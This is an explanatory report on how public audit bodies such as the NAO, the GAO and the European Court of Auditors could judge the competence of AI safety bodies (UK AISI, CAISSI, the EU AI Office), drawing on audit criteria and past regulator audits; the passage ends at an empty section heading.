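# How legislatures and public audit bodies could assess the competence of AI safety regulators

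## What do public auditors do, and which bodies oversee AI safety?

A public auditor examines how public bodies use money and reports its findings to the legislature. It is independent of the ministers and officials it examines. The highest such office in a state or union is called its supreme audit institution. Examples are the National Audit Office (NAO) in the United Kingdom, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the United States and the European Court of Auditors in the European Union. These offices have examined regulators of hazardous industries and new technologies for decades.

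Since 2023, governments have also set up AI safety bodies, public bodies that test advanced AI or regulate it for safety. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the European Union, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Legislatures rely on these bodies to judge a technology that few legislators understand, so they need a way to tell whether the bodies do this well.

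### Performance audit

The most familiar kind of audit is the financial audit, in which the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair. The NAO's opinion usually also covers "regularity", meaning whether the body raised and spent its money as Parliament intended. A body can meet both standards without achieving anything.

A performance audit is an independent examination of whether a public body works economically, efficiently and effectively. In Britain this standard is called value for money, meaning the best use of resources to achieve the intended outcomes. According to the National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the office certified 413 sets of accounts that year and published 61 value-for-money reports, including investigations and "lessons learned" pieces. A British public body can therefore expect a financial audit every year but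 a performance audit only occasionally.

Restaurant inspection makes a simple example. Suppose a city spends £1 million a year on it, and its inspectors make 5,000 visits.

- Economy is about the price of what goes in. Could the city have hired equally good inspectors for less?
- Efficiency is about how much comes out for what goes in. Each visit costs £200. If a similar city pays £150 for a visit of the same quality, the auditor will want to know why.
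- Effectiveness is about the result. Do fewer people get food poisoning?

The tests can conflict. By visiting only small sandwich shops near the office, the inspectors could raise the count to 7,000 visits and cut the cost of each to about £143, but the dirtiest kitchens in town would be no cleaner. Auditors distinguish between outputs, which are what a body produces, such as visits or test reports, and outcomes, which are the changes in the world that those outputs should bring about.

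Unlike an auditor, a judge in a judicial review decides whether a regulator stayed within its legal powers and followed a fair procedure. The National Audit Office's *An Overview of Regulation for the new Parliament 2023-24* (2024) lists court action among the ways of holding a regulator to account, alongside parliamentary committees, the regulator's own board, its sponsoring department and the NAO. A regulator that never took on a difficult company might win every case brought against it, but an auditor might still criticise its performance.

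The word "audit" can also cause confusion because people in the AI field often use it for a test of an AI model, and public auditors sometimes run such tests themselves. In November 2026 the GAO found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That test assessed four companies' products. To audit the government's own testers, an auditor would have to find out whether they had looked for the same weakness, found it, and told anyone who could do something about it.

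### Who audits, and for whom

The head of the National Audit Office (NAO) is the Comptroller and Auditor General, currently Gareth Davies, who is an Officer of the House of Commons and not a civil servant. The monarch appoints the Comptroller after a Commons vote on a motion that the prime minister can move only with the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts (usually called the Public Accounts Committee, or PAC). The PAC uses the NAO's reports to question the responsible officials in public, and the NAO supported 57 of its sessions in 2025-26. The main witness is normally an accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for a body's handling of public money. The NAO can recommend changes but cannot order them, so much of its influence comes from these hearings.

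In the United States, Congress has more control over what gets audited. According to GAO (2025), Congress directs what the office works on but not how it does the work or what it finds. In the UK, the Comptroller and Auditor General decides what to examine, though the PAC can make proposals. A congressional committee can therefore expect to get an audit of CAISI if it asks for one, while a British committee would have to persuade the Comptroller and Auditor General to audit UK AISI. The GAO's head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. Agencies audited by the GAO see a draft and may comment before publication.

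American departments and agencies also have inspectors general, who audit and investigate them from within. Inspectors general report both to the head of their department or agency and to Congress, and they follow the Yellow Book, the same professional standards the GAO uses. Their position is weaker than the GAO's in one respect, because a president can dismiss a department's inspector general after giving Congress notice and reasons. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, whose inspector general reviews the whole department each year. Its latest review, *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2026), covers the most serious problems facing the department and its bureaus in fiscal year 2027. Such a review can reveal a small unit's problems without a dedicated audit.

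The European Court of Auditors audits the EU's accounts every year but, despite its name, does not try cases or impose penalties. It also publishes performance audits, called "special reports". It sends these to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The Parliament's Committee on Budgetary Control draws on the Court's work for the "discharge", an annual vote on whether the Commission has managed the budget acceptably.

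### What the NAO may not question

The National Audit Act 1983 bars the Comptroller and Auditor General from questioning the merits of a department's policy objectives. The National Audit Office tells members of Parliament that it takes the objective as given and looks at whether the government has used the money in the best way to reach it.

This restriction still leaves the NAO a lot to examine. Suppose ministers want UK AISI to test the most capable models before release, with the companies' consent. The NAO could not report that Britain ought to license AI models instead, or that it ought to leave the industry alone. It could report how many of the important models the institute had tested before release, how late the companies had given access, and whether the department had planned for a refusal. If the results were bad enough, readers would doubt that testing by consent works. The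 NAO would still be within its powers, because the ministers' objective was to get the models tested, and consent was a means to that.

The auditor's scope for criticism depends heavily on how ministers word the objective. It is much narrower if they say the aim is a cooperative relationship with industry, because cooperation is then the policy. The GAO has more freedom because it addresses some recommendations to Congress itself, and these can include changing the law.

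### UK AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament created it or gives it powers over companies, which let it test their models voluntarily. Unlike most British regulators, it has no accounting officer of its own, so the department's most senior civil servant would answer for it before the PAC.

CAISSI is in a similar position but has been through more upheaval. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before taking its present name. It gets access to models through agreements. NIST's March slides (NIST, 2026), which use the older name, describe memoranda of understanding that give it privileged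 access to models before and after release. Under these memoranda, developers waive their terms of service so that the centre's staff can try to break through a model's safeguards, and the centre shares its results confidentially.

The centre has no statute of its own, so the executive can easily rename, redirect or move it. This matters for an audit because auditors measure a body against its mandate. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would also have renamed it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but it had not taken that name by late November.

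CAISSI's present mandate extends beyond safety. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An auditor who took the mandate as given would have to count success in guarding against such regulation as good performance. A member of Congress who wanted to know whether CAISSI protects the public from dangerous models would need to request an audit of that specific question.

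CAISSI also shares American model testing with other agencies. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a scheme for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary and does not require a license. It reports that the National Security Agency leads the work on a classified benchmarking process and on the framework for early access, with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the federal cybersecurity agency and the Defense Department. It does not list NIST among the bodies assigned to that work. An audit confined to CAISSI would therefore miss much of what the government does with a model before release.

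The centre's lines of command have also shifted. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In the Reuters article, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director at the time, and the head of NIST was filling in. The Commerce Department's inspector general audits that department, so decisions about testing would fall outside the inspector general's remit if they moved to the White House.

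The EU AI Office, by contrast, is backed by statute. It can enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties covering dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under the Act the Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents, evaluate models, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

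These powers legally belong to the Commission, and the office is one of its departments, not a separate agency. An audit of the office would therefore be an audit of the Commission, which the European Court of Auditors routinely audits. But the office shares responsibility for other parts of the Act with national authorities, which enforce the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices for many AI systems, and with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which covers the EU's own institutions. The Commission concedes that enforcement will depend in part on whether member states designate those authorities properly and give them enough resources. National auditors would be the natural bodies to check that.

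### Why the difference changes what competence means

UK AISI and CAISSI are AI safety institutes: they test and research models but cannot compel companies. The EU AI Office is an AI safety regulator, with legal power to demand information, set conditions or impose penalties. This distinction affects the standard for judging a body's work, but not whether the body can be audited. The National Audit Office notes that there is no single agreed definition of a regulator, and that one count of British regulators in 2020 came to 58 and another in 2024 came to 116. Its remit covers public spending, so it can audit UK AISI whether or not the institute counts as a regulator.

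If a company refuses to hand over a new model before release, the refusal is weak evidence about the competence of UK AISI or CAISI. An auditor could ask whether staff had given the company reason to cooperate, by keeping its secrets and returning useful results, but the institutes have no other way to get the model. The EU AI Office can demand access and fine companies that refuse, so the test of its competence starts with how its staff respond to the refusal. An auditor could ask whether they sent a formal demand and followed it up, and whether a fine would have survived a challenge in court.

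An institute therefore needs mostly scientific and practical competence. Its tests have to detect the dangers they look for, and the results have to reach someone who can act on them in time. A regulator needs the same ability, or access to someone who has it. It must also choose its cases well, build evidence to a legal standard and be willing to use its powers against companies with very good lawyers.

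Auditors who miss the distinction may blame an institute for problems it had no power to fix. The Congressional Research Service warns that the American scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines the covered models too narrowly or if the review period is too short. Even excellent staff at CAISSI could not close most of those gaps, so an auditor would need to direct the finding to the White House and Congress. Auditors can also be too lenient. An institute keeps its access by staying on good terms with the companies it tests, so an auditor who counted signed agreements as a success might be rewarding it for going easy on them.

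The line between the two kinds of body is also less clear in practice than in name. In 2026 the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, although CAISSI's voluntary agreements don't give the centre that power. If an institute's test results can feed into such an order, a wrong result may force a company to withdraw a safe product or leave a dangerous one on sale. The institute's evidence therefore needs to be nearly as solid as a regulator's, even though another body issues the order.

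### Whether anyone has audited them yet

Searches up to early December 2026 found no completed performance audit by the NAO, the GAO or the European Court of Auditors devoted to UK AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office.

The evidence is best for Britain. On 24 November 2026, the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page listed recent and planned work on topics including research infrastructure, research grants, drug pricing and military drones, but nothing on UK AISI. The page shows the latest work, not the full catalogue. For the GAO, the European Court of Auditors and the Commerce Department's inspector general, the result rests on general searches rather than a check of their own lists, so the searches could have missed an obscure or very recent report.

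Financial audits do cover AI safety bodies, as part of their parent organisations' accounts. On 16 July 2026, the NAO published its report on the science department's 2025-26 accounts, which include UK AISI's spending. The European Court of Auditors covers the AI Office when it audits the Commission's accounts.

The absence of performance audits is not very surprising. The EU AI Office had been enforcing its main rules for only four months. CAISSI's allocation is $10 million a year, according to ABC News, and an auditor who chose subjects by the money at stake would be unlikely to choose it. The case for auditing such a small body has to rest on what could happen if it does its job badly.

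## By what criteria do auditors judge a regulator?

An auditor needs standards, called audit criteria, to judge whether a regulator is weak. The NAO and the GAO have each written a set. The NAO's set covers regulators of every kind, from food safety to gambling. The GAO wrote its set to judge the oversight of nuclear weapons plants and later applied it to offshore drilling and dangerous pathogens.

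### The parts of an audit finding

The current edition of the Yellow Book is the GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024). It applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025, so it would govern any new GAO audit of CAISSI. An audit starts from a question about a programme, which the auditor answers by comparing evidence with criteria, according to *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, a chapter of an older edition. In Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a guide for auditors, a full finding has four parts:

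- Criteria: what the law requires, or what good practice would achieve.
- Condition: what the auditor actually found.
- Cause: why the condition falls short of the criteria.
- Effect: the harm that the shortfall has done or could do.

A recommendation normally follows from the cause.

One example is the GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit of the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that handle especially dangerous pathogens and toxins ("select agents"), such as Ebola virus and anthrax bacteria. Two agencies run the programme: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Both own laboratories that the programme inspects. To reduce this conflict of interest, they agreed in March 2015 that CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories owned by the agriculture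 department.

The GAO used that agreement as a criterion. The condition was that APHIS had since led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories. The cause was that APHIS officials had overlooked the change and the programme had no process to check that anyone followed it. The effect was that the programme could not be confident that its main safeguard against conflicts of interest worked. The GAO recommended that the agencies set up such a process.

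An audit's result depends heavily on the criterion. An auditor who only counted completed inspections would have given APHIS credit for all three. The cause of a problem matters just as much, because it determines who should receive the recommendation. If APHIS had led those inspections because Congress had given CDC too little money to send anyone, a new checking procedure would not have helped.

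### The NAO's 24 principles

The National Audit Office's *Principles of effective regulation* (2021) draws on the office's past audits of regulators. It groups 24 principles into a cycle of four stages: design, analyse, intervene and learn. Under each principle, the NAO lists what it expects to see. It then gives separate considerations for policymakers, who decide the overall framework, and for regulators, who have to work within it. The NAO has since used the principles in an audit of Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

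The design stage has seven principles, on purpose, objectives, accountability, independence, powers, funding, and organisational structure and culture. An auditor using them would ask:

- What problem is the regulation supposed to solve, and does the public know?
- If two objectives conflict, has anyone decided how to settle the conflict?
- Who answers to Parliament if something goes wrong?
- How independent is the regulator of ministers and companies, and where is that written down?
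- Do its powers and money match what it has to do?

The NAO regards this stage as the most important to get right from the start, because correcting a mistake later may require a new law. The Gambling Commission, for example, had found that it lacked skills in cryptocurrency and addictive technologies, but it could not change the licence fees that paid for its work.

The NAO expects a formal statement of how independent a regulator is, and a shared understanding of the reasons, but it does not insist that every regulator be independent. If a regulator is inside a government department, the NAO asks how it makes up for any lack of independence, for instance through public reporting and challenge from outside board members. An auditor could ask the same of UK AISI, which is inside a department.

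At the analyse stage, the NAO looks at how well a regulator understands the field it regulates. The six principles for this stage cover data, the citizen's perspective, companies' compliance and incentives, engagement with interested groups, capacity, and looking ahead. Auditors check whether the regulator has reliable, recent information about what companies are doing and knows what is missing. They also check whether it understands why a company might break the rules, and whether it has the skills its work requires and a plan for getting the ones it lacks. The NAO also expects the regulator to look for mismatches between its own capacity and that of the companies, which the NAO has found to be a problem in complex sectors. The mismatch between an AI safety body and a leading AI company is likely to be among the largest.

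The intervene stage covers what a regulator does when it finds a problem. The first of its six principles is to have a "theory of change", an explanation of how an action is supposed to produce the result. For UK AISI, the theory might be that testers find a way around a model's safeguards and tell the company, the company fixes the weakness before release, and fewer criminals get help from the model. An auditor can check each step separately. The other principles are setting priorities by risk, having a range of tools, acting consistently, keeping interventions proportionate and responding quickly to new problems. The auditor would ask whether the regulator has options between sending a letter and prosecuting, and how it chooses among them. The food safety regulator's crime unit, for example, had to work through police forces because it lacked the full range of investigative powers.

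The learn stage has five principles: governance, performance measurement, evaluation, cooperation and transparency. Auditors ask whether a board challenges the regulator's managers, whether the regulator measures outcomes as well as outputs and tries to estimate how much of any improvement it caused, and whether it publishes the results. The National Audit Office names poor coordination between regulatory bodies as a major cause of past failures. Questions about coordination would be awkward for the US government, which has divided the testing of AI models among CAISI, the National Security Agency and others.

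### The history of the GAO's five elements

The GAO's criteria came out of a dispute over who should check the safety of the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants. The department ran the plants through contractors and also regulated their safety. *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (GAO, 1987), testimony to Congress that June, described what an outside safety board would need. J. Dexter Peach (1987), an assistant comptroller general, explained the five elements more fully in October testimony with the same title.

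The first was independence from the department, because production goals could override safety. Peach cited the Fernald plant in Ohio, where, according to the department's own documents, managers had put production ahead of workers' safety and health. The second was technical capability, both at the top and among the staff who did the detailed analysis, so that the board would not depend too much on the department's information. The third was the ability to review facilities as needed, with clear access to buildings and records. The fifth was public access to unclassified findings.

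The fourth element was authority, which had a narrower meaning in 1987 than it has now. The board had to be able to make the department address its findings. Peach warned that without this power the board could become a "consultant-type" organisation. He described an outside expert panel that had recently reviewed a reactor in Washington State. The panel raised fundamental safety issues, nearly all of which the department already knew about from its own studies. The department did not have to act on them or explain itself.

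The Senate bill that Peach assessed would have required the department to carry out each of the board's recommendations or tell the board and Congress why it would not. The department could refuse the most important ones only if they were infeasible, it lacked the money, or the president granted a national security exemption. Peach concluded that the bill clearly met all five elements, which do not include a power to impose fines.

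The next year, the GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) used the five elements to assess the charter of a 12-member nuclear safety advisory committee set up by the energy department. The committee failed on independence because the energy secretary appointed its members, the department paid for its work, and it had to coordinate any new inquiry with the secretary. It failed on authority because the charter made it "solely advisory". The auditors could not tell whether it would publish its findings. They asked Congress to create an independent overseer by law, and in September 1988 Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The GAO said the law included many of the features it had recommended, but that it was too soon to judge how effective the board could be.

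Twenty years later, the GAO revised the elements for an audit of the energy department's internal safety office. *Nuclear Safety* (2008) merged the ability to perform reviews with the authority to have findings addressed, and added enforcement authority as a separate element. The 1987 criteria had not covered enforcement because the department gained those powers only around the time Congress created the board.

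The safety office fell short on all five criteria. It did not know that 31 of the department's 205 high-hazard nuclear facilities lacked safety analyses that met the current requirements. It could fine contractors, but 9 of the 25 most frequently cited violations were at least as common in 2007 as in 2005. The GAO therefore considered both whether the office could impose penalties and whether those penalties worked.

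The department called the draft fundamentally flawed and complained that the GAO had measured the office against a preconceived opinion of what its job should be. The GAO answered that it had set out to examine whether the office's structure and functions allowed effective independent oversight, not to assess safety management across the whole department. That answers only part of the complaint, because the department had deliberately left some of the checking to the offices that ran the plants, thinking a second check redundant. The five elements rest on the assumption that an independent second check is worth having, so an auditor cannot use them to prove that it is. The department still acted on all five recommendations, two of which the GAO had loosened after the department objected, and the GAO closed them as implemented.

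After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Frank Rusco, a GAO director, extended the elements from nuclear safety to offshore drilling. In *Oil And Gas Management* (Rusco, 2010), his testimony on the government's plan to reorganise its offshore drilling regulator, he argued that they applied because drilling, like nuclear work, carries a small chance of an accident with far-reaching effects. He had not analysed the plan in detail, and used the elements mainly to organise the GAO's earlier findings. Under independence, he included gifts that officials had received from the industry, so the test now covered personal ties as well as organisational structure.

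By 2017 the wording was general enough for almost any hazard.

| Element | What it required in 1987 | What it required in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separation from the energy department | Structural separation from the organisations it oversees |
| Ability to perform reviews | Reviews of facilities as needed, with access to sites and records | The access and working knowledge to check compliance |
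| Technical expertise | Enough knowledge, at staff level too, to understand how the facilities work | Enough expert staff to make sound assessments of safety and security |
| Transparency | Public access to unclassified findings and recommendations | Access to key information, where applicable, for the people most affected |
| Enforcement authority | Power to make the department address findings | Clear and sufficient power to make organisations comply |

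The 2017 definition is stricter than Peach's on enforcement but looser on openness. Peach wanted the public to see the overseer's unclassified findings, whereas the 2017 definition leaves room to argue about which information is "key" and who is "most affected".

### One audit in full: the Select Agent Program

The Select Agent Program had 276 registered laboratories when the GAO audited it. Members of a House committee had asked for the audit after a series of alarming mistakes. In 2015, for example, the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over a 12-year period.

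The audit ran from July 2016 to October 2017. The GAO first discussed the five elements with officials, experts and non-governmental organisations to check that they suited pathogen regulation, a sensible precaution after the energy department's complaint in 2008. The auditors then read the programme's rules, inspection checklists and enforcement records, and compared some of its inspection data with other sources to check that the data were reliable. They also interviewed inspectors, senior officials and representatives of 18 registered laboratories, and warned that those 18 could not be taken to represent all 276.

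The auditors also needed people who could judge the science. The GAO worked with the National Academy of Sciences to hold a two-day meeting of 18 experts, all screened for conflicts of interest. Some specialized in microbiology or biological safety, and others in fields such as nuclear, airline and food safety. For comparison, the auditors visited regulators in Britain and Canada and spoke to officials from four other European countries and from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

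The programme had shortcomings on every element.

The programme failed the structural test of independence because CDC and APHIS owned some of the laboratories it regulated. Officials and many laboratory representatives saw advantages in this arrangement, since inspectors could ask the agencies' scientists for help. The agencies had also partly separated inspectors from the laboratories they inspected. In 2003, for instance, CDC moved its part of the programme into an office that had no registered laboratories. But the agencies had generally made such changes only after outsiders raised concerns, and the programme had never formally assessed all the risks of its structure.

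The programme did better on its ability to perform reviews. Inspectors could enter any registered laboratory without notice, and most of the laboratory representatives thought the inspectors knew enough to do the job. But inspectors spent time counting vials and going through inventory records, even checking that a "Rob" in one record matched a "Robert" in another. Experts told the GAO that this did little to prevent theft, because a thief could take a sample from a vial and grow more of it without the count changing. Nobody had reported a theft since 2003, and the serious recent incidents had all been accidents. APHIS officials replied that the programme's mandate was to focus on security. They added that it is much easier to check a lock on a door than to check whether people are working safely. AI testers could make the same mistake by running the tests that are easiest to score.

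On technical expertise, most inspectors had advanced degrees, but the programme had too few inspectors. At CDC, 7 of the 51 inspector posts were vacant. In 2016 about 27% of its inspection reports missed the 30-day target, and the slowest took 224 working days. APHIS had assigned a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping. Some APHIS inspectors relied on CDC colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge, which weakened the programme's independence by creating a conflict of interest when the laboratory belonged to CDC.

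The programme kept the locations of laboratories, the pathogens they held and the details of violations secret, mainly for security reasons. It had published its first annual report in 2016. Many laboratory representatives thought the public already got enough information, but many also wanted to hear more about accidents at other laboratories so they could avoid repeating them. The GAO asked the agencies to work out what more they could share with the laboratories, but did not say how much the programme should publish.

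Enforcement depended on the programme using powers it already had. It could suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, or refer a violation to investigators who could fine the laboratory up to $500,000. From 2003 to 2016 it suspended or revoked 10 registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory, and the investigators had never fined a federal laboratory. The health department's inspector general had decided against such fines, partly because the federal government would gain no money overall. The GAO had already asked for consistent enforcement criteria in 2016, and the programme finished its guidance in September 2017. None of the new recommendations dealt with enforcement.

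The comparisons with Britain and Canada supported the GAO's criticism of the vial counting, since neither country did it at every inspection. They were less clear on independence, because Britain's regulator was separate from all the laboratories it inspected, but Canada's belonged to the same department as some of them.

The GAO made 11 recommendations covering six different actions, five of which it addressed to both agencies. It later closed all 11 as implemented.

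| Element | What the GAO recommended | What the agencies did |
|---|---|---|
| Independence (1 recommendation) | Write down how the APHIS director of the programme reports to the head of APHIS | APHIS issued a written procedure in April 2018 |
| Independence (2) | Make sure each agency follows the agreement on who inspects whom | The agencies issued a joint procedure in December 2017 and now check who is leading before each inspection |
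| Independence (2) | Regularly assess the risks of the programme's structure and act on them | An outside review in March 2019 made eight recommendations, and the programme had acted on a number of them by September 2020 |
| Ability to perform reviews (2) | Identify the riskiest laboratory activities and direct inspections at them | By September 2020 the programme was scheduling inspections by scores for each laboratory's size, pathogens and past compliance |
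| Transparency (2) | Decide what more to share with laboratories | In May 2018 the agencies chose common violations, equipment failures and good practice |
| Technical expertise (2) | Plan staffing and training jointly | The agencies assessed their joint needs and by September 2020 had created 12 courses for new inspectors and 6 for experienced ones |

This is a good record, though "implemented" means that the GAO accepted what the agencies had done, not that laboratories had fewer accidents. In the fourth row, the GAO had asked which activities were most dangerous, and the programme responded with a way to rank laboratories instead. A ranking helps inspectors decide where to go, but they could still spend their visits counting vials.

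The GAO's definition of independence was also stricter than its recommendations. The GAO asked the government to understand and manage the conflict of interest, and none of its 11 recommendations was to move the programme out of CDC and APHIS.

### How the two sets of criteria compare

The NAO's principles cover the whole life of a regulatory system, including the costs that rules impose on companies and whether anyone evaluates the results. The GAO's five elements cover neither costs nor evaluation, so a regulator could meet them all and still waste its own time and that of the companies it regulates. When the GAO criticised the programme's poorly targeted inspections in 2017, it also relied on general federal standards that require managers to identify and respond to risks.

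The GAO's narrower list makes sense for rare disasters, because an overseer's accident record is weak evidence of its quality. Suppose a good overseer would allow one serious accident every 50 years on average, and a poor one would allow one every 25 years. The chance of a decade without an accident is about 82% under the good overseer and 67% under the poor one, so ten quiet years would barely help an auditor tell them apart. Auditors can learn more by checking whether the overseer can enter facilities, understand what it finds and make operators fix problems.

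AI safety bodies deal with both frequent and rare dangers. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks often enough for an auditor to look for trends, so the NAO's questions about measurement and evaluation are practical for that risk. An AI-assisted biological attack that killed thousands would be the kind of rare event the GAO had in mind. For catastrophic risks, an auditor would do best to start with the five elements and add the NAO's questions about priorities, costs and learning.

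Neither set of criteria has a pass mark. The GAO described its 2017 assessment as qualitative, and both the energy department's safety office and the Select Agent Program fell short on every element. If even long-established overseers fail to "fully meet" the criteria, a legislature would learn very little from the fact that an AI safety body also failed, and more from how far it fell short and why.

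### Judging an institute that cannot compel anyone

UK AISI and CAISSI fail the criterion of enforcement authority because they were designed without it. Their ability to perform reviews is also fragile, because they can examine an unreleased model only if the company agrees. An institute is also less transparent if it promises to keep results confidential in return for access, as CAISSI does. But a voluntary institute can still have excellent scientists and be structurally separate from the companies it tests. An auditor can fairly hold it to the standard on expertise, provided its budget allows it to hire the people it needs.

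The 1987 version of the authority element would be easier for an institute to meet. A legislature could require companies to respond to each serious finding within 30 days, either by fixing the problem or by publicly explaining why they would not. The institute still could not fine a company or block a release.

The 1988 audit is the best precedent for deciding who is at fault. The GAO found that the advisory committee lacked independence and authority, and it asked Congress to fix this. It did not criticise the committee's members, who had not written their own charter. Today's institutes are in a similar position, since the executive created both UK AISI and CAISSI without a statute. Their lack of power therefore counts first against the ministers and officials who designed them, and then against a legislature that knows about it and does not fix it.

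In Britain, the NAO already has a criterion for reporting such a weakness, because one of its design principles is that a regulator's powers should match its objectives.

An institute that lacks power can still be at fault for how it responds. The National Audit Office expects regulators to look for gaps in their powers and make the case for closing them. Suppose three of ten companies refuse to hand over their models before release. If the institute promptly tells ministers and they do nothing, the ministers are at fault. But an auditor should criticise the institute if its annual report describes cooperation with industry as excellent. The same goes for a body that rarely uses the powers it has, like the Select Agent Program in its dealings with federal laboratories.

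Defenders of an institute could object, as the energy department did, that nobody meant it to be an overseer. An auditor should take this objection seriously and check what the government has told the public. If ministers point to the institute's tests as the reason people are safe from dangerous models, they are relying on it as an overseer, and the five elements are a fair standard for judging it. If they describe it only as a research body, the auditor should judge it on its research and tell the legislature that the country has no overseer for these models.

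## Can a regulator be audited before its rules take effect?

A regulator can be audited before its rules take effect, but the auditor can only examine its preparations. A preparedness audit assesses whether a body is ready for duties that have not yet fully begun. The National Audit Office (NAO) carried one out on Ofcom, the communications regulator, which the government chose in 2020 to enforce a planned law on online safety. The NAO's report, *Preparedness for online safety regulation*, came out in July 2023, three months before the Online Safety Bill became law. Ofcom has been enforcing parts of the Act since 2025, so its enforcement record can now be compared with the audit.

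The Act requires social media companies, search engines and pornography sites to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom writes codes of practice explaining how, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It checks whether each company has adequate systems for dealing with such content, and does not rule on individual posts.

### What the NAO examined

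The question was whether Ofcom and its sponsoring department were far enough along. The NAO had written its principles of effective regulation for existing regulators, but argued that they apply equally to a new one. It drew its criteria from them:

- Was the planned system of rules clear and robust?
- Was Ofcom working out where it would need to intervene?
- Would its interventions be proportionate and timely?
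- Did it have arrangements to report on its performance, evaluate its effects and work with other bodies?

The auditors gathered most of their evidence between December 2022 and April 2023. They read board minutes, business cases and risk reports, and compared Ofcom's spending and recruitment with its original plans. They also held more than 25 interviews, some with companies such as Google, Meta and OnlyFans. Most of the interviews with Ofcom and the department were "teach-in" sessions, in which officials presented on topics the NAO had chosen and then answered questions. An auditor can learn a lot about a regulator's plans this way, but little about how well its staff will do the work.

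In July 2020 Ofcom estimated that it would need almost 350 online safety staff. By March 2023 it had 346, so recruitment was on schedule. But that February it had raised the estimate to more than 450, partly because ministers had widened the Bill and partly because it had decided to create a unit to supervise companies. It had not yet secured the money for the extra staff.

Ofcom had spent about £56 million by the end of 2022-23 and expected the total to reach £169 million by the end of 2024-25. This was higher than the original estimate of £110.5 million because it included a provisional £66 million for an additional year. Ofcom needed the extra year because the Bill was late and now covered more. Its estimate for the original period, which ran to the end of 2023-24, had fallen to £102.6 million.

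Ofcom also had more than 40 regulatory documents to write. Its preliminary research suggested that the law could apply to more than 100,000 online services, most of them with no business presence in Britain. Ofcom planned to closely supervise about 20 of the largest and riskiest services and to monitor the rest with automated tools that it was still developing.

The Bill kept changing throughout this time. In November 2022, for instance, ministers dropped its measures on content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ofcom lost little work because it had started its research with illegal content and the protection of children. The head of the NAO signed the audit on 6 June 2023, and at the end of that month the government announced another set of significant amendments. The published version of the audit warns that these could leave gaps in Ofcom's preparations.

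The National Audit Office concluded that Ofcom had made "a good start" and had done what it reasonably could by that point. Its main concern was evaluation. Consultants working for the department had found no robust baseline measurement of how much harm people suffered before the rules began. Many of the harms also had no standard definition.

The audit made seven recommendations. Ofcom was to manage the public's expectations, keep its demands for data proportionate, deal with the financial risks of the extra year, clarify its long-term finances, plan for the skills it needed, and check that company data were good enough to use. The department was to work out with Ofcom how the data Ofcom collected could support the department's own evaluation.

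### The Public Accounts Committee's questions

The Public Accounts Committee questioned Ofcom and the department in December 2023, about six weeks after the Bill became law. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, conceded that there was no "fantastic baseline" for evaluation, but said the department was working on this with Ofcom through joint structures (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Ofcom promised a register of the biggest services, which face additional duties, by the end of 2024.

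Jonathan Djanogly, an MP, asked how Ofcom would enforce the law against small companies overseas. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, replied that this might be legally difficult. If the risk was serious, she said, Ofcom would probably turn to "business disruption measures" rather than keep pursuing the company through another court process. These measures are court orders that can cut off a service's British income or block the service in Britain.

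In its February 2024 report, the committee warned that most people might wait years for tangible benefits and that this could undermine public confidence (PoliticsHome, 2024). The MPs also praised Ofcom's start, but questioned how it would manage expectations when it could not act on individual complaints (law firm Lewis Silkin, *Online safety super complaints and other developments*, 2024). Ofcom welcomed the report and said it was "on track with our plans" (LBC, *New online safety law may disappoint public without ‘tangible’ change, say MPs*). A year later, Ofcom (2025) was still corresponding with the committee about one of its recommendations.

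### How the forecasts held up

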